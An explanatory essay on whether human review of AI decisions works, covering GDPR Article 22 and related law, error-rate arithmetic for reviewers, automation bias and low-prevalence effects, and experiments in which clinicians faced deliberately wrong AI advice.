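The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them, such as refusing them a benefit, or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions where the automated decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

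Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a benefits office cannot avoid the article by having a caseworker click "confirm" on every refusal, because human involvement has to be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, not only the system's score.

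In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 can apply to a score produced before the final decision. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

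The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would then have had to ask the lender to explain the score, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that a decision is automated if it rested decisively on the score, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation can satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. This could happen if our office trained its caseworkers, warned them about automation bias and let them depart freely from the score, but they still refused nearly every claim that scored above 90.

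The more accurate the score is, the more likely this becomes, because caseworkers have better reasons to follow it. So whether a person really made the decision, in the sense of Article 22, is separate from whether that person made it more accurate. An office's caseworkers could also really make the decisions but make them less accurate, if they think hard about each claim and often overrule correct scores.

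### British and American rules

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

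British organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. They must inform people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In many cases, a person will therefore review a decision only after it has been made, when someone asks for a review. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so an office could automate refusals of housing support more easily than refusals of disability benefit.

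The White House Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices. They had to test high-impact systems before deployment, monitor them afterwards, train their operators and provide human oversight suited to the use. Where appropriate, they also had to give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal.

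An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these practices in writing, for example if following it would seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum does not bind private companies or the state governments that run many American benefit programmes. Its requirement to test and monitor the AI comes closer to measuring results than a rule that only requires a person's signature, but, like the European texts, the memorandum does not specify how often the human reviewer should be right.

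### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers have adopted human oversight without asking whether people can do it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveys 41 policies on overseeing government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by automation, as the GDPR does. Others require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, or call for some form of meaningful human input.

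He first objects that, on the available evidence, people cannot do the oversight these policies assign them. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, and giving them discretion or an explanation of the output does not reliably help. Working conditions can make this worse. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, a university news item, quotes him as saying overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

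His second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed tool look safe. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and both the agency and its supplier can avoid responsibility for harm the tool causes. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, although the company kept its method secret. The court relied partly on judges' ability to weigh the score against other information and depart from it, without having to establish that they could tell when the score was wrong.

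Green would move the main safeguard from the individual official to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Our benefits office would have to test its caseworkers on false scores before it bought the system, and publish the results. If the caseworkers caught too few of the false scores, the office could change the process or do without the score.

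This proposal keeps human review where there is evidence for it, so it is easier to accept than the preceding objection that people cannot oversee algorithms, which is a very general claim. Skitka's busy students did about as much good as harm as reviewers, and people with more time or better information might do well enough to justify their role. If they do, the reassurance that a reviewer offers isn't false, and Green's second objection is much weaker in that setting.

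His alternative also has drawbacks. Testing a system before adoption takes time, and an agency may not know the right answers to enough cases to do it. The public can also vote to approve a bad system. A private bank, for example, has no electorate, so the second stage would need to change before it could apply to most of the organisations covered by the AI Act.

### The case for keeping the duty

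Some of the best reasons for requiring human review do not depend on the average error rate. Green himself explains that lawmakers value official discretion because it lets government respond to individual circumstances that a fixed rule would miss. Suppose a claimant's income appears to double in March because a former employer has paid two years of withheld wages. A system trained on ordinary pay records might treat this as undeclared work. A caseworker can read the employer's letter and understand what happened, even if the office has never seen such a case. A reviewer who improved decisions only in these cases might barely change the overall error rate, but could matter a great deal to the people affected.

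Human involvement also makes decisions easier to contest. A claimant can tell a reviewer that the wage record belongs to someone else, and the reviewer can call the employer. The reviewer has an advantage over Skitka's students, because the claimant supplies new evidence and points to the mistake. But many people never appeal, so a right to human review on request will leave some wrong refusals in place.

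A third reason is accountability. Someone has to explain the decision to the claimant and answer for it to a court or a minister, which a statistical model can't do. Naming a reviewer achieves this only if that person had real control. Otherwise, the blame may fall on the nearest operator. In the benefits office, much of the responsibility belongs to the head of claims, who chose the time limit and can suspend the score.

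The argument from dignity is harder to test. Many people believe that no one should lose their rent money unless a person has considered their situation, and they might believe this even if the system made slightly fewer mistakes by itself. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's exclusive concern with automation bias may reflect a similar preference, with legislators tolerating some human error to preserve human autonomy. That choice is defensible, but claimants and patients bear the errors and can reasonably ask how many it allows.

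These arguments support review by someone who has time to consider the person and the power to act on what they find. A caseworker who must decide fifteen claims an hour and refuses every claim scoring above 90 gives claimants no fair hearing and little protection against a false match.

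## When review lowers the error rate: theory and arithmetic

Whether a reviewer makes an AI system's decisions more accurate depends on three numbers. The AI error rate, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review. The correction rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer turns into right decisions. The false override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong ones. The errors that remain after review are those the reviewer left uncorrected and those the reviewer introduced:

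error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office corrects 40 per cent of the system's errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of its right outputs. If the system is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, the caseworker corrects 40 of those errors but introduces 18 among the 900 right outputs. That leaves 78 wrong decisions, so review lowers the error rate from 10 per cent to 7.8. If the supplier then improves the system so that it is wrong on only 20 claims in 1,000, the same caseworker corrects 8 errors but introduces about 20, and review raises the error rate from 2 per cent to about 3.2.

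Review lowers the error rate only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. The two are equal at the break-even point:

e* = f/(c + f)

For our caseworker this is 0.02 divided by 0.42, or about 4.8 per cent. If the system is wrong less often than that, review adds errors.

| AI errors per 1,000 outputs | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
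| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

A low false override rate matters because right outputs far outnumber wrong ones. If our caseworker wrongly changed only 0.5 per cent of right outputs, the break-even point would drop to about 1.2 per cent. Skitka's students corrected about 47 per cent of their aid's errors and went wrong on about 5.6 per cent of the events it got right, which puts their break-even point near 10.7 per cent. The aid failed on 12 per cent of events, just above that point, so their checking barely reduced errors.

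Some models leave out f. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives accuracy after review as 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the AI's error rate and q is the chance that the reviewer corrects an error. In this formula the reviewer never changes a right output, so review can never do harm. That assumption may be reasonable for proofreading, where a mistake is usually obvious once found, but it is a poor description of deciding who has committed fraud.

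### Errors that cost different amounts

The break-even point weights all errors equally. Suppose the office sends caseworkers only the claims that the system proposes to refuse, and 20 in every 1,000 of those claims are honest. Our caseworker correctly approves 8 of the honest claims but also approves about 20 fraudulent ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises by about 12. But the office may judge that a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as a fraudulent payment, because it can try to recover an overpayment but can't undo an eviction. If a fraudulent payment counts as one unit of harm, the caseworker prevents 80 units and causes about 20, so the review is well worth having.

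In general, review does more good than harm when an AI error is more than (1 − e)f/(ec) times as harmful as an error the reviewer introduces. In this example the threshold is about 2.5. The office should decide how to weight the two kinds of error before it sees the results, because a large enough weight on AI errors can justify almost any review.

Review also costs money, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when it is worthwhile. A person should review an item if the chance that the system is right is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the chance that the item is still wrong after review, k is the cost of reviewing it and L is the cost of an error. If a review costs £4 and leaves 3 per cent of items wrong, and an error costs £400, the office should review any item that is less than 96 per cent likely to be right.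 If an error costs £40, the threshold falls to 87 per cent. Using a single confidence threshold for every kind of claim would therefore mean reviewing some claims unnecessarily and missing others that should be reviewed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

So far c has stayed at 40 per cent while the system improved. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, makes the classic argument for expecting c to fall.

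She begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is usually left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over because something unusual has gone wrong, when they need more skill than average. Knowledge of the process also depends on practice, since people retrieve it easily only if they use it often, and develop it only by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would not have.

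When taking over, the operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought that monitoring a computer's decisions could be impossible. A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster than the operator, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a weak basis for overruling the computer.

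Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get less practice than those in a plant with frequent alarms. Similarly, in a mathematical model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people must work a larger share of cases themselves to keep their skill as the AI improves. Testing whether reviewers lose skill in practice requires studies of systems in use.

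Bainbridge reasoned from a few earlier studies and did not measure how often operators failed. Her argument is strongest where the reviewer sees only what the computer sees. But our caseworker can compare the date of birth on the wage record with the one on the claim, or phone the employer. The caseworker can therefore discover that the system has matched the wrong person without being better than the system at predicting fraud.

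### Watching for rare errors

People also get worse at watching the longer they do it, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge cites experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She adds that requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

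In vigilance experiments, the signal appears only briefly. This resembles the work of a human on the loop, such as the operator in our benefits office who watches automatic payments pass on a screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that screening is different because the image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on. A caseworker who opens each file works as a screener does, but people miss rare targets in screening too.

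Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one display in a hundred did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

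It also seems to occur among experts doing their real jobs. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms (breast X-rays) with known diagnoses into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Half showed cancer, but cancers still made up only about 1 per cent of all the scans. The 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 per cent. The two settings differed in other ways, and only one radiologist read each planted case in the clinic. Lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, though, because one would expect radiologists to try harder when they believed the patients were real.

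If a reviewer's targets are the AI's errors, improving the AI makes targets rarer, and c should fall. The effect on f is less obvious. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It measured sensitivity (how well people tell targets from non-targets) separately from the criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting a target). When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change significantly.

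A reviewer who demands more evidence before overruling the AI will correct fewer errors but also spoil fewer right outputs. Suppose our caseworker's caution lowers c from 40 to 20 per cent. In the standard model of signal detection, if sensitivity stays the same, f falls from 2 per cent to about 0.4, and the break-even point drops from 4.8 per cent to about 2. With a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the cautious caseworker would correct about four errors in every 1,000 claims and introduce about four. Review no longer raises the error rate, as it did in the calculation with fixed values, but the office is paying for a check that leaves the number of errors about the same.

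The effect may be larger in the laboratory than in workplaces. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right, which few workplaces can do, and they found signs of publication bias. The cause of the effect is also unsettled. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses in its 60-person experiment to drifting attention. A caseworker whose mind wanders would correct fewer errors but might still change as many correct outputs to wrong ones, so review could still raise the error rate.

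Particular kinds of error can be much rarer than errors in general, and reviewers may be more likely to miss them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for illegal items. They found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those appearing less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A caseworker might learn to catch confused wage records, which turn up every week, and still miss a fault that affects two claimants a year.

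### What a reviewer gains by checking

Even a reviewer who could spot every error has less reason to look for them as the AI improves. Suppose the office pays a caseworker £1 for each right decision, and careful checking corrects 40 per cent of the system's errors. When the system is wrong on 10 per cent of claims, checking earns the caseworker an extra 4p a claim on average. When it is wrong on 1 per cent, checking earns 0.4p and takes just as long. To restore the original incentive, the office would have to pay £10 for each right decision.

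Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's analysis of this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin and colleagues prove a more general version. As the AI's error rate p falls, pay that is proportional to the number of right decisions must rise at least in proportion to 1/p to sustain a given level of effort. More elaborate accuracy-based schemes may slow the increase, but the payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

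These results assume that reviewers care only about money and effort. Most caseworkers earn a salary, and many would be upset to learn that their mistake had left someone unable to pay rent. But time spent confirming a correct score is time they can't give to a claimant with a complicated case, so reducing effort may be a sensible response to a good system. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people tried less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) uses a formal model to argue that the loss of effort can outweigh the gain in accuracy, so that a person does worse with a better AI than with a weaker one.

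Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much checking is worthwhile for someone who wants to save time overall. In his main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85 per cent of the AI's drafts are wrong. Above that level, a worker who knows the error rate and checks for the best length of time lets through the same 0.85 per cent. A more accurate AI saves this worker time, but fewer errors get through only once the AI's own error rate is below 0.85 per cent and its drafts are no longer worth checking.

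The worker may also misjudge the AI. In the same example, if the AI has a high error rate and the worker believes it is ten times more reliable than it is, the worker saves about 12 minutes on each task but eventually loses 33.5 minutes overall because more errors get through. A worker who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo concludes that too little trust is the safer mistake, but in his model a suspicious worker only wastes time and never overrides a correct draft. In a benefits office, suspicion can also lead to wrong decisions.

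### Mistakes that the system and the reviewer share

If a system is wrong on 5 per cent of claims and a caseworker deciding alone is wrong on 10 per cent, both will be wrong on 0.5 per cent only if their mistakes are independent. The same claims are often hard for both, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The same problem arises when two people verify the same face match.

Suppose that 100 claims in 1,000 are hard, perhaps because the claimant has had several employers and some records are missing. The system is wrong on 40 of the hard claims and 10 of the 900 easy ones (5 per cent overall). The caseworker alone would be wrong on 55 of the hard claims and 45 of the easy ones (10 per cent overall). If their mistakes are independent within each group, both are wrong on 22 hard claims (55 per cent of 40) and about 0.5 of an easy one. That is 2.25 per cent of all claims, four and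 a half times the manager's figure. The caseworker can correct 55 per cent of the system's errors, not the 90 per cent the manager expected. Even this assumes that seeing the wrong score does not influence the caseworker, and it leaves out any correct scores that the caseworker wrongly changes.

Some evidence suggests that people who search twice repeat their misses mainly on difficult items. *Errors in visual search* reports that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look may find them, but tend to miss the same faint targets again. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people who saw certain displays twice missed the same target both times in 12.8 per cent of cases, compared with 6.8 per cent expected by chance. An AI and a person may share fewer misses than one person's two attempts do, so each workplace needs to measure the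 overlap.

People may also count the same evidence twice, an error that Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. For example, a caseworker who finds a wage record suspicious and then sees a high score may feel doubly sure, even though the system based the score on the same record. In their model, the AI's advice is valuable to the extent that it adds to what the person already knows. By the same reasoning, a second caseworker who reads the same file adds less than one who telephones the employer.

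### When the volume grows

A caseworker who spends six hours a day on review, at four minutes a claim, can review 90 claims. If the system starts processing 900 claims a day and the office hires no one, each claim gets 24 seconds. That might be long enough to read the score and press a button, but probably not to open the wage record and compare the details. The office could truthfully report that a person had reviewed every claim, even if c had fallen almost to zero.

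The office can keep four-minute reviews by hiring nine more caseworkers or by reviewing only 90 of the 900 claims. If it picks the 90 at random and the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the original caseworker will see about 9 errors, correct three or four of them, and introduce one or two new ones. The caseworker will not see the other 81 errors. If the office can instead pick 90 claims in which 30 per cent of the scores are wrong, the caseworker will correct about 11 errors and introduce about one. The benefit depends on knowing where the system is likely to be wrong, and the caseworker may never see a mistake the system makes with high confidence.

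*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same limit in software, where AI agents can write far more code but human reviewers have no more time to check it. A more accurate AI does not necessarily solve the problem. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a review agency makes half as many mistakes per application as before but receives three times as many applications because developers are using AI, so it approves 50 per cent more harmful ones.

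### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Theory can't give the values of c and f for a particular workplace. The 40 and 2 per cent used here are invented, and the values assumed can determine the result of an analysis. *READY or Not* (2026) analyses when organisations can safely deploy AI agents, given an assumed success rate for human reviewers. Lowering that rate from 90 to 80 per cent raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points, to 76 per cent, with the agents unchanged.

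To test its caseworkers, the benefits office could take old claims with known correct outcomes and change the names and other identifying details. It would give some claims wrong scores and others right ones, then add them to the normal queue. The share of wrong scores that caseworkers correct estimates c, and the share of right scores they wrongly override estimates f. The office would have to stop the test claims before paying them. Evans and colleagues did much the same with their mammograms, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case during routine work. They suggest hospitals could use the method as a regular audit. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes repeating such tests over time to see whether reviewers' ability is declining.

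The planted errors should resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing past cases in which a person corrected the AI's mistake. They would also pay reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails. But Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Too many planted errors would also distort the measurement, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones.

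The office should estimate c from reviewers' final decisions, not from the errors they suspect. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44 per cent of these errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. But they revised only 21 per cent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17 per cent where it was right. Using 44 per cent as c would therefore greatly overstate what their review achieved.

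Small tests leave much uncertainty. If caseworkers correct 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimate of c is 40 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 22 to 61 per cent. If they also wrongly change 2 of 100 right scores, the interval for f runs from about 0.6 to 7 per cent. The break-even point is then about 1 per cent at the most favourable ends of these intervals and about 24 per cent at the least favourable, so the office would have learned almost nothing about whether to keep the review. With the same rates in a test of 200 planted errors and 2,000 right scores, the range for the break-even point narrows to about 3 to 7.5 per cent.

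The office need not plant most of those 2,000 right scores, because right scores are common in ordinary work. It can estimate f from a random sample of finished claims, which investigators re-examine blind, as in the risk register. It can use the same sample to estimate e, which it also needs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system's error rate is below a break-even point of 4.8 per cent, investigators would have to check about 62 of its scores and find none wrong.

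## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Several research teams have planted errors in AI advice and recorded how radiologists, other doctors and teachers responded. Because the researchers know the right answer to each case, their results sometimes include a correction rate and a false override rate for people doing a version of their own job.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was a new product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

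The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience. Very experienced readers chose the right category 82.3 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, a false override rate of 17.7 per cent. Their correction rate, the share of wrong suggestions for which they still chose the right category, was 45.5 per cent. The last two columns of the table apply the review formulas to an AI that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, as this one was on the 40 test mammograms.

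| Readers | Correction rate (c) | False override rate (f) | Wrong after review (AI alone: 30%) | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% | 28% |

Experience more than doubled the correction rate but barely changed the false override rate. By this calculation, even the very experienced readers hardly improved on a poor system, and the other two groups made its results worse. If both rates stayed the same, a system that was wrong on 5 per cent of mammograms would do better alone than with a reader from any of the three groups.

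They might not stay the same, because readers may override a system less often once they have seen it perform well for months. The BI-RADS scale may also make f look worse than it is, because a reader who picks the category next to the right one counts as wrong, even where both categories would lead to the same treatment.

Skitka's question about whether her students failed to look at contrary evidence, or looked and discounted it, also applies here. Dratsch's team planned to use eye-tracking to study how radiologists decide, according to *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a news report from the radiology society RSNA. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment that did track readers' eyes. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Readers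 also fixed their gaze less often and for less time on these cases. At least part of the problem with such errors of omission seems to be that people look less.

### An AI system that fails gradually

A tool that a hospital tested thoroughly before buying can still get worse in use, for example after a faulty software update. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied whether doctors would notice. They recruited 48 people, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system for each one.

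The participants had read that the system was 96 per cent accurate when its developers tested it. The researchers edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also replaced the on-screen picture of each sound with one from a different recording.

Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten to 58 per cent in the last. Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly between blocks. Harder recordings are therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

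In the first block, participants were less accurate than the system they were checking, which was right 90 per cent of the time. The researchers do not report how often participants changed the AI's right answers to wrong ones, but the averages imply a rate between about 10 per cent, if everyone missed the AI's one error in that block, and about 21 per cent, if everyone caught it.

In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so the accuracy of 58 per cent was also the correction rate. This is higher than the figures for mammograms, but the participants had only two answers to choose from, so guessing at random would have corrected 50 per cent of the errors.

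Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 reported a decline. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy fell from 90 per cent to zero.

Participants who answered before seeing the recommendation also became less sure of their first answers, although these were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 per cent may have led people to doubt their own hearing when they disagreed with it. That would be an unfortunate effect of telling reviewers how accurate a system is, which the AI Act and NIST both encourage.

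Under the AI Act, overseers should also be able to monitor a system for anomalies. These results are a reason not to leave that to individual doctors, who see one patient at a time. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed to spot a failing system, because they can follow its results over many patients. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight.

The experiment had several weaknesses as a test of hospital practice. Nearly half the participants reported no professional experience, though the researchers found that experience did not affect the results. Participants could not examine a patient or look up a blood pressure reading. The system also got worse much faster than most real ones would, and the blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the later ones. The last block combined wrong recommendations with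 mismatched pictures, so the researchers can't separate their effects.

Doctors may miss an AI's mistakes even when they see what happens to the patients. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues, in which an AI labelled patients with an invented disease as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment. In the first, the treatment worked moderately well for both groups, but doctors judged it highly effective for the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second, patients recovered at the same rate with or without the treatment, but the doctors failed to recognise this. The doctors did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study.

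Viñas attributes the mistake partly to a causal illusion, the belief that one thing causes another when it does not. The doctors had to compare recovery rates between groups to see that the AI was wrong. A caseworker who remembers a few high-scoring claims that turned out to be fraudulent could make a similar mistake about the fraud score.

### Whether to decide before seeing the AI's answer

Some participants in the heart-sounds experiment answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. This remedy, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people less easily swayed by a wrong recommendation, because they have already examined the evidence and committed to an answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to do better.

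In the last block, the group that decided first was right on 52 per cent of the sounds, compared with 65 per cent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Each group had 24 members and their scores varied widely, so a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from 2 points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from deciding first unlikely in that block, but it doesn't establish that deciding first does harm. After seeing the AI's answer, people who had already judged a sound correctly often changed their minds.

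A larger study led from Columbia University suggests the opposite. In it, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from AI. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), was followed by publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, some participants saw only a diagnosis and the system's confidence in it, while others also saw similar images, a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the system, or an explanation written by a language model.

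According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If these are percentage points measured from the same starting accuracy, explanations would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than about 38 per cent of the time. A developer who looked only at that average would conclude that the explanations worked, even though they made people with the misdiagnosed conditions more likely to believe the wrong answer.

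The physicians' accuracy remained steady even when a wrong diagnosis came with a convincing explanation. Medical students, who knew some medicine but had little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while beginners may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

But the physicians too deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a view, especially when it came with an explanation from the language model. Columbia University's account concludes that physicians' ability to catch the AI's errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

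The heart-sounds result suggests that conclusion is too strong, though the two studies measured different things. Deferring less to an AI improves accuracy only on the cases it gets wrong. The systems also differed. Schlicker and colleagues' participants saw a recommendation of "normal" or "abnormal", while the effect of order among Xu's physicians was particularly strong when they read a written argument first. Judging a case first could plausibly protect people more from an argument than from a one-word answer, but neither study tested this directly.

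If that is right, the benefits office has more reason to hide the paragraph explaining a score than the score until the caseworker has read the file. Either way, the caseworker would have to assess the claim from scratch, which takes time the office bought the system to save.

### Doctors trained to use a language model

In these experiments the AI's answer appeared on every case. But doctors who use a chatbot can decide whether to consult it, and training might help them use it critically. In a randomised trial between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had been trained in AI and could choose whether to consult a chatbot (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

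The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from short written descriptions, called vignettes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical references. Half the physicians had access to the recommendations as ChatGPT produced them. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three vignettes.

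Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. They assessed the diagnoses each participant had considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. First-choice diagnoses were right 90.5 per cent of the time in the group with unaltered recommendations and 76.1 per cent in the group with planted errors.

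Those averages cover all six vignettes, so they understate how much worse the second group did on the three with planted errors. If its members did as well as the first group on the other three, their first choice was correct on only about 62 per cent of the vignettes with errors. The corresponding false override rate would be about 10 per cent if ChatGPT's unaltered first choices were all correct.

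The 62 per cent probably overstates how well physicians corrected errors they had seen. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others did as well as the first group, those who consulted it were right on about half the vignettes with errors.

The 20 hours of training did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained group for comparison. The same team later tested behavioural nudges in a separate trial (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

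### Is it the machine, or the wrong information?

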